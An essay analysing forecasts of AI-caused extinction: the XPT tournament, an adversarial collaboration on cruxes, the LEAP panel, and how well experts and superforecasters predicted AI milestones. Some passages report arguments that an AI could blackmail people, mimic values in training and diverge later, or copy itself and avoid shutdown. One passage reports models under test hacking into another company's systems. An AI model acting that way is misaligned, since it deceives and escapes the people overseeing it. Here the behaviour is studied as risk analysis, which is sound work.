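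The answers people gave before the event suggest selection. People who knew little about the subject arrived with estimates similar to those of self-described experts, so they were already worried when they chose to attend a talk with that title. If hearing the arguments had a large and lasting effect, the experts should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. But the effect may fade, or the experts may also have heard good counterarguments.

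Self-selection probably mattered more than the talk. Before Soares spoke, the audience's mean was 34 points above the machine learning researchers' 16.2%, and the event raised it by only 6 more. Some of that gap must come from the extra assumption, the answer ranges and the two and a half years between the surveys. But the audience was also unusual on a question that was worded the same way in other surveys. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

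Kestin and Soares add that career choices may lower machine learning researchers' estimates. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity has a good reason not to build it, so 5% could be too low for much the same reason that the safety researchers' 25% could be too high.

Exposure to the arguments does not worry everyone. In the XPT, Karger and colleagues found that months of debate with specialists barely moved the superforecasters. The debate lasted far longer than a one-hour lecture, but the superforecasters heard both sides throughout and had not joined because a book's title alarmed them. How people respond to the arguments seems to depend heavily on who they are, which makes it hard to separate the effect of studying the arguments from the effect of who chooses to study them, even when researchers question the same people twice.

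### Who volunteered for the XPT

The XPT's organisers wrote to universities and companies to recruit experts. They also recruited through organisations that work on existential risk and advertised on blogs, Twitter and an online forum for effective altruists. The 80 experts they chose included AI specialists and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. These figures cover all 80 experts, so the shares among the AI specialists could be higher or lower. There is no separate figure for work on AI safety. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts also tended to be younger than people might expect.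 He considered the question of who the experts were to be a very good criticism of the tournament.

Going to a meetup is a loose tie, and some people may go because they already worry about AI. Still, the 42% of experts who have this tie could shift the group's median a long way. In the extreme case, where they all gave high answers and the other 58% answered exactly as superforecasters did, the experts' median would be higher than about 86% of the superforecasters' answers (0.50 / 0.58 ≈ 0.86).

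One reader of the results suggested that the tournament may also have selected experts who were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. Superforecasters were used to long tournaments, but for an expert, four months of forecasting human extinction was a strange way to spend time. The high dropout rate among experts fits this suggestion, though nobody tested the participants' personalities.

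Selection may also have made the XPT understate the gap between experts and superforecasters. Karger thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join. Karger is not very concerned about this because the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier research. That is only modest reassurance, since the earlier estimates may also have come from volunteers. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

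### Disagreement within the groups

Measured as ratios, estimates differ much less between groups than within them. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, the two medians in the XPT differ by a factor of 8, while the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. A single eccentric answer can produce a ratio that large, so leaving out the extremes gives a fairer comparison. With seven people excluded, the middle 90% of estimates from superforecasters and specialists together ran from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of almost 400,000.

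Ratios can exaggerate disagreement among people who all think the risk is negligible. Someone who answers one in a million and someone who answers one in a trillion differ by a factor of a million, but they would probably support the same policies. In percentage points, half of the superforecasters fall between 0% and 0.38%, a much narrower range than the 2.6-point gap between the two groups' medians.

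The AI experts were deeply divided on either measure. Apart from two much lower answers, their estimates for 2100 ranged from one in a thousand to near certainty, spread roughly evenly on a scale where each step multiplies the risk by ten. If the spread were exactly even, about a fifth of them would be below the superforecasters' median. For 2030, the AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters', but the experts' own answers differed by a factor of around ten billion. The 15 generalists agreed most closely about 2100, with answers within a factor of about 100 of one another. They may agree because they share good evidence or because they belong to the same community.

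When opinions vary this much, the median of a small group depends heavily on who turns up. Suppose the answers of the 29 AI experts were spread evenly between 0.1% and 100% on the same scale. The median is the 15th answer:

0.1% × 10^(3 × 15/30) ≈ 3.2%

This is close to their actual median of 3%. If six more sceptics had joined and given very low answers, the median would have been the 12th-lowest of the original answers, or about 1.6%. Six more very worried people would have raised it to about 6.3%. So adding six people could have made the experts' median anything from 4 to 17 times the superforecasters'. Closing the gap almost completely would have required adding about 18 sceptics, all with estimates below 0.4%, to the original 29 experts.

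## What do high and low estimators disagree about?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views of AI risk to look for the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents study a question together and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

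### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven participants were "AI skeptics", who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The organisers picked them for the quality of their written reasoning and their willingness to cooperate. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other eleven were "AI concerned", whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them, and several had good public forecasting records.

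Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants then argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

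The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Argument probably caused only part of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

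Weak debate is a poor explanation for the disagreement in this project, although some readers had blamed it for the lack of convergence in the XPT. When the organisers asked participants for the best arguments on each side, each group's summary of the opposing case closely matched the other group's own. Participants may have listed arguments without having thought them through, and three of the concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics. But Karger told Rodriguez that there was no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where dozens had not.

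### How to measure a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which in this study meant events, mostly with deadlines of 2030 or earlier, that would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into 37 forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated each participant's implied estimate if the event did not happen, since the overall estimate must equal the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities.

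The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of two participants, under the aliases Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (who was concerned).

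| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that METR reports these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael start 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR reports the abilities, the gap grows to about 30.3 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. If it does not, the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. To weigh the two cases, the study needs one probability for the event, so it averages the pair's odds (using the geometric mean) and gets about 22%. The expected gap is then

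0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

So the crux should bring the two groups' estimates about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, and they calculate that the crux would reduce it by 5.35%.

Even this expected convergence depends on the probability used for the event. With Yael's 31.5% instead of 22%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as at the start. Nobody can consistently expect new evidence to lower their own estimate on average, since they would have lowered it already. The gap is expected to shrink only because Blake thinks the dangerous abilities are less likely to appear, so the crux mainly tests whose forecast about the next few years is better.

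### The strongest cruxes

The METR question narrowed the disagreement most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The next best question, whether an AI would write and release better AI-writing software without permission, did so for only seven. The table gives group medians for some of the more revealing questions. Each median can come from a different person, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent.

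| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned estimate of catastrophe: if yes / if no | Sceptical estimate of catastrophe: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group reports the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
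| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Both groups would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. News that leading alignment researchers had become much less worried would greatly change the concerned group's view but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. They think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of convincing new evidence, but only if they trusted the judgement of the people who had changed their minds.

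Apart from that, the groups were unsure about different things. The concerned participants wanted to know whether anyone could control advanced AI, while the sceptics wanted to know whether technologies that could kill everyone were coming and whether AI systems would seize power given the chance. Karger suggested that the war question may have mattered to the concerned group because a war between great powers could set off a rush to build military AI, similar to the Manhattan Project. Some much-discussed events, such as faster American economic growth or a legal requirement to test AI systems before release, would not have changed the median estimate in either group.

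No single question explained more than a small part of the disagreement. The sceptics' low estimates mathematically limit how much one question could explain. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to a discovery that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Several events together might explain more, but the organisers did not ask about combinations.

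The answers were also unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters in quick succession, the second far larger than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. The 17% was lower than their estimate if the disasters did not happen. A terrible accident could show that AI is dangerous, or it could frighten governments into controlling AI, and participants seem to have changed their minds about which effect would be larger. Such shifts make the exact ranking of the cruxes doubtful, but the finding that none of them closed the gap is more reliable.

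### A quarrel about timing

The two sides' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the human population or causing people's average rating of their own lives to fall below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these disasters | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
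| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group put the total risk at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger this century, while the sceptics expected most of it later. Both groups thought it very likely that "powerful AI", able to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, would exist by 2100 (88% for the concerned, 90% for the sceptics). But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

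Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon the danger would arrive, and many of the sceptics do not think AI is safe. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone who expects the danger in 300 years can support the same research as someone who expects it in 20, but has less reason to want an emergency halt.

Timing explains only part of the disagreement. With the deadline held at 2100, adding milder disasters reduced the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to less than 5. Extending the deadline to 3023 then reduced it to 1.3. Asking about more kinds of harm therefore narrowed the ratio more than extending the deadline did. In percentage points, only the later deadline narrowed the gap, which rose from 20 points for existential catastrophe to 27 for the wider set of disasters by 2100, then fell to 10 by 3023. The groups could still disagree sharply about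 whether AI will ever kill everyone.

Participants could also interpret the questions differently. Karger noted that two people who both expect "powerful AI" may imagine very different levels of ability. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as the main force shaping the future if people followed the advice of AI systems that served them well. Some participants did not regard such a shift in power as bad.

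### How fast AI will advance

The sceptics could accept powerful AI by 2100 and still expect humans to stay in charge for centuries, because they thought AI would need much longer to take control. They pointed to self-driving cars, which handled most situations years before they could handle the rare, awkward ones. An AI that did 95% of mental work might likewise depend on people for the rest. It would also need to act in the physical world, and moving about and handling objects have often been harder for machines than reasoning. Some thought useful training data would run out, or that businesses would take decades to adopt AI.

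Concerned participants replied that each of these obstacles could be overcome quickly once AI took over AI research, because each system would build a better one faster than human researchers could. They thought that existing methods, cleverly combined and given more computing power, might be enough to reach that point. They also argued that an AI would not have to wait for robots, because it could get people to act for it by paying, persuading or blackmailing them.

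Growth forecasts showed this difference most clearly. The concerned group gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics (11.2%) was below the lowest in the concerned group (15%). But agreeing on the speed of change would not settle the disagreement about risk, because the participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, because it would require extremely capable AI. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, often because an AI that produced so much wealth would have to be under control.

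### Whether AI will have dangerous goals

Both sides accepted that an AI could, in principle, have goals incompatible with human survival, but the sceptics doubted that this was likely. They argued that few of the goals an AI might have require killing everyone, and that an AI that cared nothing for people might prefer to do pure mathematics. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Others argued that a capable system would often find easier ways to achieve its goals than deception and violence, and that systems trained on human writing would pick up human values.

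Citing instrumental convergence, the concerned participants argued that an AI indifferent to humans could still destroy them, either by using up the land and energy they need or by removing them as a possible threat. They also warned that a system could imitate human behaviour in training without sharing the motives behind it, then act differently in a new situation. They thought that even if most developers built AI with modest goals, somebody would eventually build one whose goals had no limits.

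Field's survey found a similar division between experts who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The cockroach comparison supports the sceptics' view less than it seems to, because humans have wiped out many species without trying, usually by taking over their habitat. But instrumental convergence shows only that a system would have a reason to seek power, and other reasons could outweigh it. The sceptics wanted to see power-seeking in real systems before giving it much weight, which is why the METR question could raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

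### Whether society will respond, and whether anyone would survive

The sceptics expected warning signs and expected people to act on them. They gave a median chance of 20.4% that humanity would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, whether because of a collective decision, its cost or something else. The concerned group's median was 4%. Concerned participants thought that competition would push companies and governments to take risks, and that an AI much more capable than humans might give no useful warning.

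Each side could find support in the events of 2026. In a letter that summer, AI company employees wrote that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, which is the problem the concerned participants described. But heads of rival companies called for a joint slowdown within days of the public warnings in September, as the sceptics might have predicted.

Many XPT teams had stressed the difficulty of killing everyone, but this accounted for a smaller part of the dispute. The organisers asked for the chance that, at some point before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics' estimate was about eight times as high as when the question required nearly everyone to die, but the concerned group's was still 32 times as high as theirs. One concerned participant argued that a system willing to kill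 most people would have no reason to spare the rest and might kill them just by building over the planet.

### Which outcome needs explaining

Behind the arguments about AI lay a disagreement about how to predict anything new. The sceptics started from history, in which the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. They saw extinction as the end of a long chain of unlikely events. If it takes five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability is

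0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

Concerned participants turned the chain around. They took as their model the arrival of a more intelligent species, which has often been fatal to others, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Survival then becomes the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it takes five successes, and each has an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

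The two calculations use the same arithmetic, and the second even assumes that most things go well. Their results, 3% and 67%, differ because each starts from a different view of which outcome is normal. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one route to extinction underestimates the risk if there are other routes, and multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival overestimates it if one success, such as a reliable way to control AI, would secure several of the others.

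The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics had seen many such arguments fail and preferred to start from the record of similar events. Both approaches are defensible. The record is a poor guide if nothing like advanced AI has happened before, but the groups also disagree about whether that is true.

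### Conditional trees and the expert panel

The institute also looked for better cruxes by interviewing AI specialists. In a study from May 2022 to October 2023, it asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to build conditional trees. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as a way to produce more useful forecasting questions. An expert names a near-term event that would change the risk, then assumes it has happened and names a later event that would change the risk again. The events form a tree with a probability at each fork.

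Eight superforecasters then judged how informative each question would be about extinction by 2100. The questions due in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the four most informative questions to the public. They covered whether AI would take over administrative power, whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years, whether developers would shut down a system for seeking power, and whether the response to an AI catastrophe would be inadequate. The method improves the questions, but it cannot show what would persuade people who are already worried, because the only judges were eight superforecasters.

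The Forecasting Research Institute's three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), covers a much larger group of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The survey is meant to record what these groups believe and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

LEAP's first results fit the finding that short-term expectations explain little of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute reported few differences between the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, though the experts tended to expect more progress where they differed. It also reported that the two groups had been about equally accurate on the XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The larger gap was between the experts and the public, who expected much slower progress. This counts against the view that fear of extinction comes from expecting rapid progress,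 since the public is more worried than the superforecasters. But the LEAP experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, so their views cannot be treated as those of the concerned participants of 2023.

Later rounds have addressed the mechanisms in dispute more directly. In one, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI speeding up its own development. In another, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute repeated a question from the first round for the first time, which lets it track changes of mind using the same wording.

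In the summer of 2026, the panel also forecast economic growth under different assumptions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, even if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The 2023 question about 15% growth had a different deadline and region, but these experts seem much nearer to the sceptics, who answered 2%, than to the concerned group, who answered 43%.

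### Which cruxes have resolved

Most of the 2023 questions stay open until 2030, but one has almost certainly been settled. That question was whether AI would supply the key ideas for solving an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, a Millennium Prize problem, or the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. Under the question's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers makes the final decision.

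The sceptics had given this a median chance of 20% and the concerned group 10%. Both groups thought it unlikely, but the sceptics were closer. The LEAP experts did no better when the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked them, in August and September 2025, when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. They gave it a 20% chance by 2030, according to Bazir, and it happened little more than a year after the survey.

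A famous proof by AI would be a weak crux in the argument about extinction, because even this historic advance in AI's abilities would leave the two sides about as far apart as before. The sceptics said that it would leave their estimate at 0.12%, and the concerned group said that theirs would be 20%, slightly lower than without the proof.

Both groups also estimated the chance that AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters by 2030. The concerned group put it at 33% and the sceptics at 19%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025 the best AI models had overtaken the public but still trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). In a Metaculus tournament the following spring, one AI system finished 33rd in a field of more than 1,100 people. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters'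 predictions, argues that the best results will come from combining people with AI.

The concerned group gave a 30% chance, and the sceptics 5%, that developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. Hacking on its own initiative was one of the behaviours that counted as seeking power. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into systems at Hugging Face. The break-in seems to meet that part of the question, but stopping a test is not clearly an attempt to disable the system. One break-in also does not show that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, as the METR question requires.

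One crux is whether at least three of five alignment researchers will have halved their estimates by 2030. If they haven't, the concerned group expects to be more worried than it was in 2023, while the median sceptic expects no change. The two sides look likely to move further apart on this crux, because three of the five researchers, Paul Christiano, Nate Soares and Neel Nanda, did not sound reassured in 2026.

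Early results should also favour the concerned group, regardless of which group has better judgement. A question resolves as soon as the event happens; otherwise it stays open until the deadline. The concerned participants gave most of these events a higher chance than the sceptics did, so their correct forecasts will tend to be confirmed first, and many of the sceptics' cannot be confirmed before 2030.

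## Whose past forecasts about AI came true?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100, and years in which nothing happens are weak evidence of who is right. If a year passes without the catastrophic loss of control to which Paul Christiano gave a 4% chance, someone who gave it no chance will have done only slightly better. The alternative is to check how each group did on questions about AI that already have answers, and then ask whether success on those questions is related to being right about extinction.

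### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, makes such comparisons possible. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the outcome counts as 1:

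Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

Experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so both groups did much worse on this question than someone who simply guessed 50%. But even good forecasters sometimes give a low chance to something that then happens, so an average over many questions is more informative.

Superforecasters' pooled forecasts are accurate. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives them a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.195 for those of ordinary forecasters (lower is better). It also points out that tournament organisers choose specific questions with a deadline and a clear answer, such as whether a country will enter a recession within a year. Few of the questions that matter for extinction meet these criteria.

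### The XPT questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, including some on AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who were about as accurate as the 3rd percentile of participants.

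On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
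| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are not independent, because language models improving faster than people expected explains much of each result. Counted as a single surprise, they were roughly 3 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If they were independent, that factor would be about 65.

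The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI may reflect high expectations for the technologies they work on rather than a better understanding of AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

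Forecasters have been too cautious about AI in other contests too. Grey and Segerie describe one that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran in 2021, in which professional forecasters badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They underestimated progress again in a follow-up for 2023. Grey and Segerie add that experts did even worse, but this claim is largely guesswork because nobody had recorded machine learning researchers' own forecasts before the 2021 contest.

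*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, published by Open Philanthropy, found that the crowd had no overall tendency to expect too much or too little progress. When it did expect too much, though, it tended to miss by a wide margin.

Individual participants in the XPT did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the rule.

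### Whether accurate forecasters worry less

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to help judge whose long-run estimates to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

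The 2025 result is compatible with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 finding that participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, because predicting answers and predicting events are different skills. Accuracy about events is more relevant here, so the 2025 result weakens the case for low estimates that was based on the 2023 finding, but it does not strengthen the case for high estimates. With only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, a modest correlation in either direction could easily go undetected.

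The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will have made a far more serious error than they did on the Mathematical Olympiad, though the result would depend on his judgement alone.

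### Machine learning researchers' milestones

In the 2016 ESPAI, 352 machine learning researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, pointed out that the results would eventually show how reliable individual experts were, since respondents expected many of the milestones within a decade, which has now passed.

The first assessments of the researchers' forecasts were favourable. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged that six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers had been badly wrong only about the computer game Angry Birds, where they were 90% sure AI would have beaten the best humans by then. That may not count as a mistake, because the survey was about when a leading lab could reach each milestone if it tried, and few labs have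 tried this one.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* reached a similar conclusion using a more formal method. It counted ten milestones as having happened by February 2023, when the researchers' answers implied about nine, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if every forecast date had been 1.5 times as far away (0.26) or 1.5 times nearer (0.29). The researchers as a group therefore did not consistently predict milestones too early or too late.

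That 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose someone had known only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, without any idea which, and had given each one a 31% chance. The average score would have been

0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21

So the researchers predicted fairly well how many milestones AI would reach, but their forecasts for individual milestones added little information about which ones. The score also depends on who judges whether a milestone was reached. Alexander counted the high-school history essay as achieved, while *Scoring forecasts* did not. Its author later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could probably write one, and calculated that counting it would raise the score to 0.24, barely better than always forecasting 50%.

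The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much more clearly wrong. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, eight of them outside the respondents' 90% range, and none came later. AI had already reached some of the milestones when the survey went out. For example, a poker program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, but the median respondent expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Alexander also says that ChatGPT, released within months of the survey, reached five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

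Alexander's explanation is that many people give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whenever they are asked, so a hard but solvable problem is always five or ten years away. In the six years from 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for a typical milestone moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. This habit did no harm in 2016, when many of the milestones really were several years away, but it led to errors in 2022, when some had already been reached. On this view, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky. Grace and colleagues themselves acknowledge signs that respondents are "not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we asked".

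The largest errors have been in mathematics. The table gives the dates at which respondents saw a 50% chance of AI succeeding. The 2016 and 2022 figures are medians from Alexander, and the 2023 figures are from Grace and colleagues. Grace and colleagues combined the answers differently, so small changes between columns mean little.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Reached |
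|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2019 |
| Simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Good answers to factual questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | By 2033 | 2022 |
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2023 |
| Angry Birds, better than the best humans | 2020 | 2024 | By 2033 | Not by 2023 |
| Theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Largely by 2026 |
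| A famous unsolved mathematical problem | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | 2026, at least with human help |

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem.

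The Riemann proof does not quite meet ESPAI's condition. The survey asked when AI could solve such a problem "without more input from humans", and MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, with Claude supplying a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But the milestone only has to be feasible, meaning that a well-funded lab could do it within a year if it chose to. After 2026, it is hard to argue that AI is more than a year from being able to solve at least one problem on the list unaided. The 2023 survey's forecast of 2050 was more than 20 years too late.

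The other mathematical milestone is also strict, because AI must choose the theorems itself and prove them routinely. Even so, after the results of 2026, the even chance that the 2023 respondents gave it by 2045 looks too low. They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before reaching either milestone, so they misjudged how hard mathematics would be compared with other tasks.

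A forecast that gives an event even odds by a certain date leaves a substantial chance that it will happen well before then. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be proving publishable theorems by 2026, so what happened was surprising but within the range they had allowed for. The same group gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025. That date passed without such machines, as the forecast implied was likely.

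### Safety researchers and company heads

Nobody seems to have scored the forecasts of AI safety researchers as a profession, but 421 people with similar views made forecasts about 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Most were early in their careers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

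| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
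| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents expected very fast progress and were mostly right about the benchmarks. When they were wrong, they underestimated progress more often than they overestimated it. Their task was easier than that of the XPT participants, though, because they were forecasting only a year ahead. Some of the progress had also happened before many of them answered. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey was open.

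Their record was weaker on questions closer to danger. OpenAI rates how much its models could contribute to several kinds of catastrophe, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives an average Brier score of

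(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

That is slightly worse than saying 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill. The weapons forecast contributed most to the poor score. Many respondents doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts had made the same mistake in another study.

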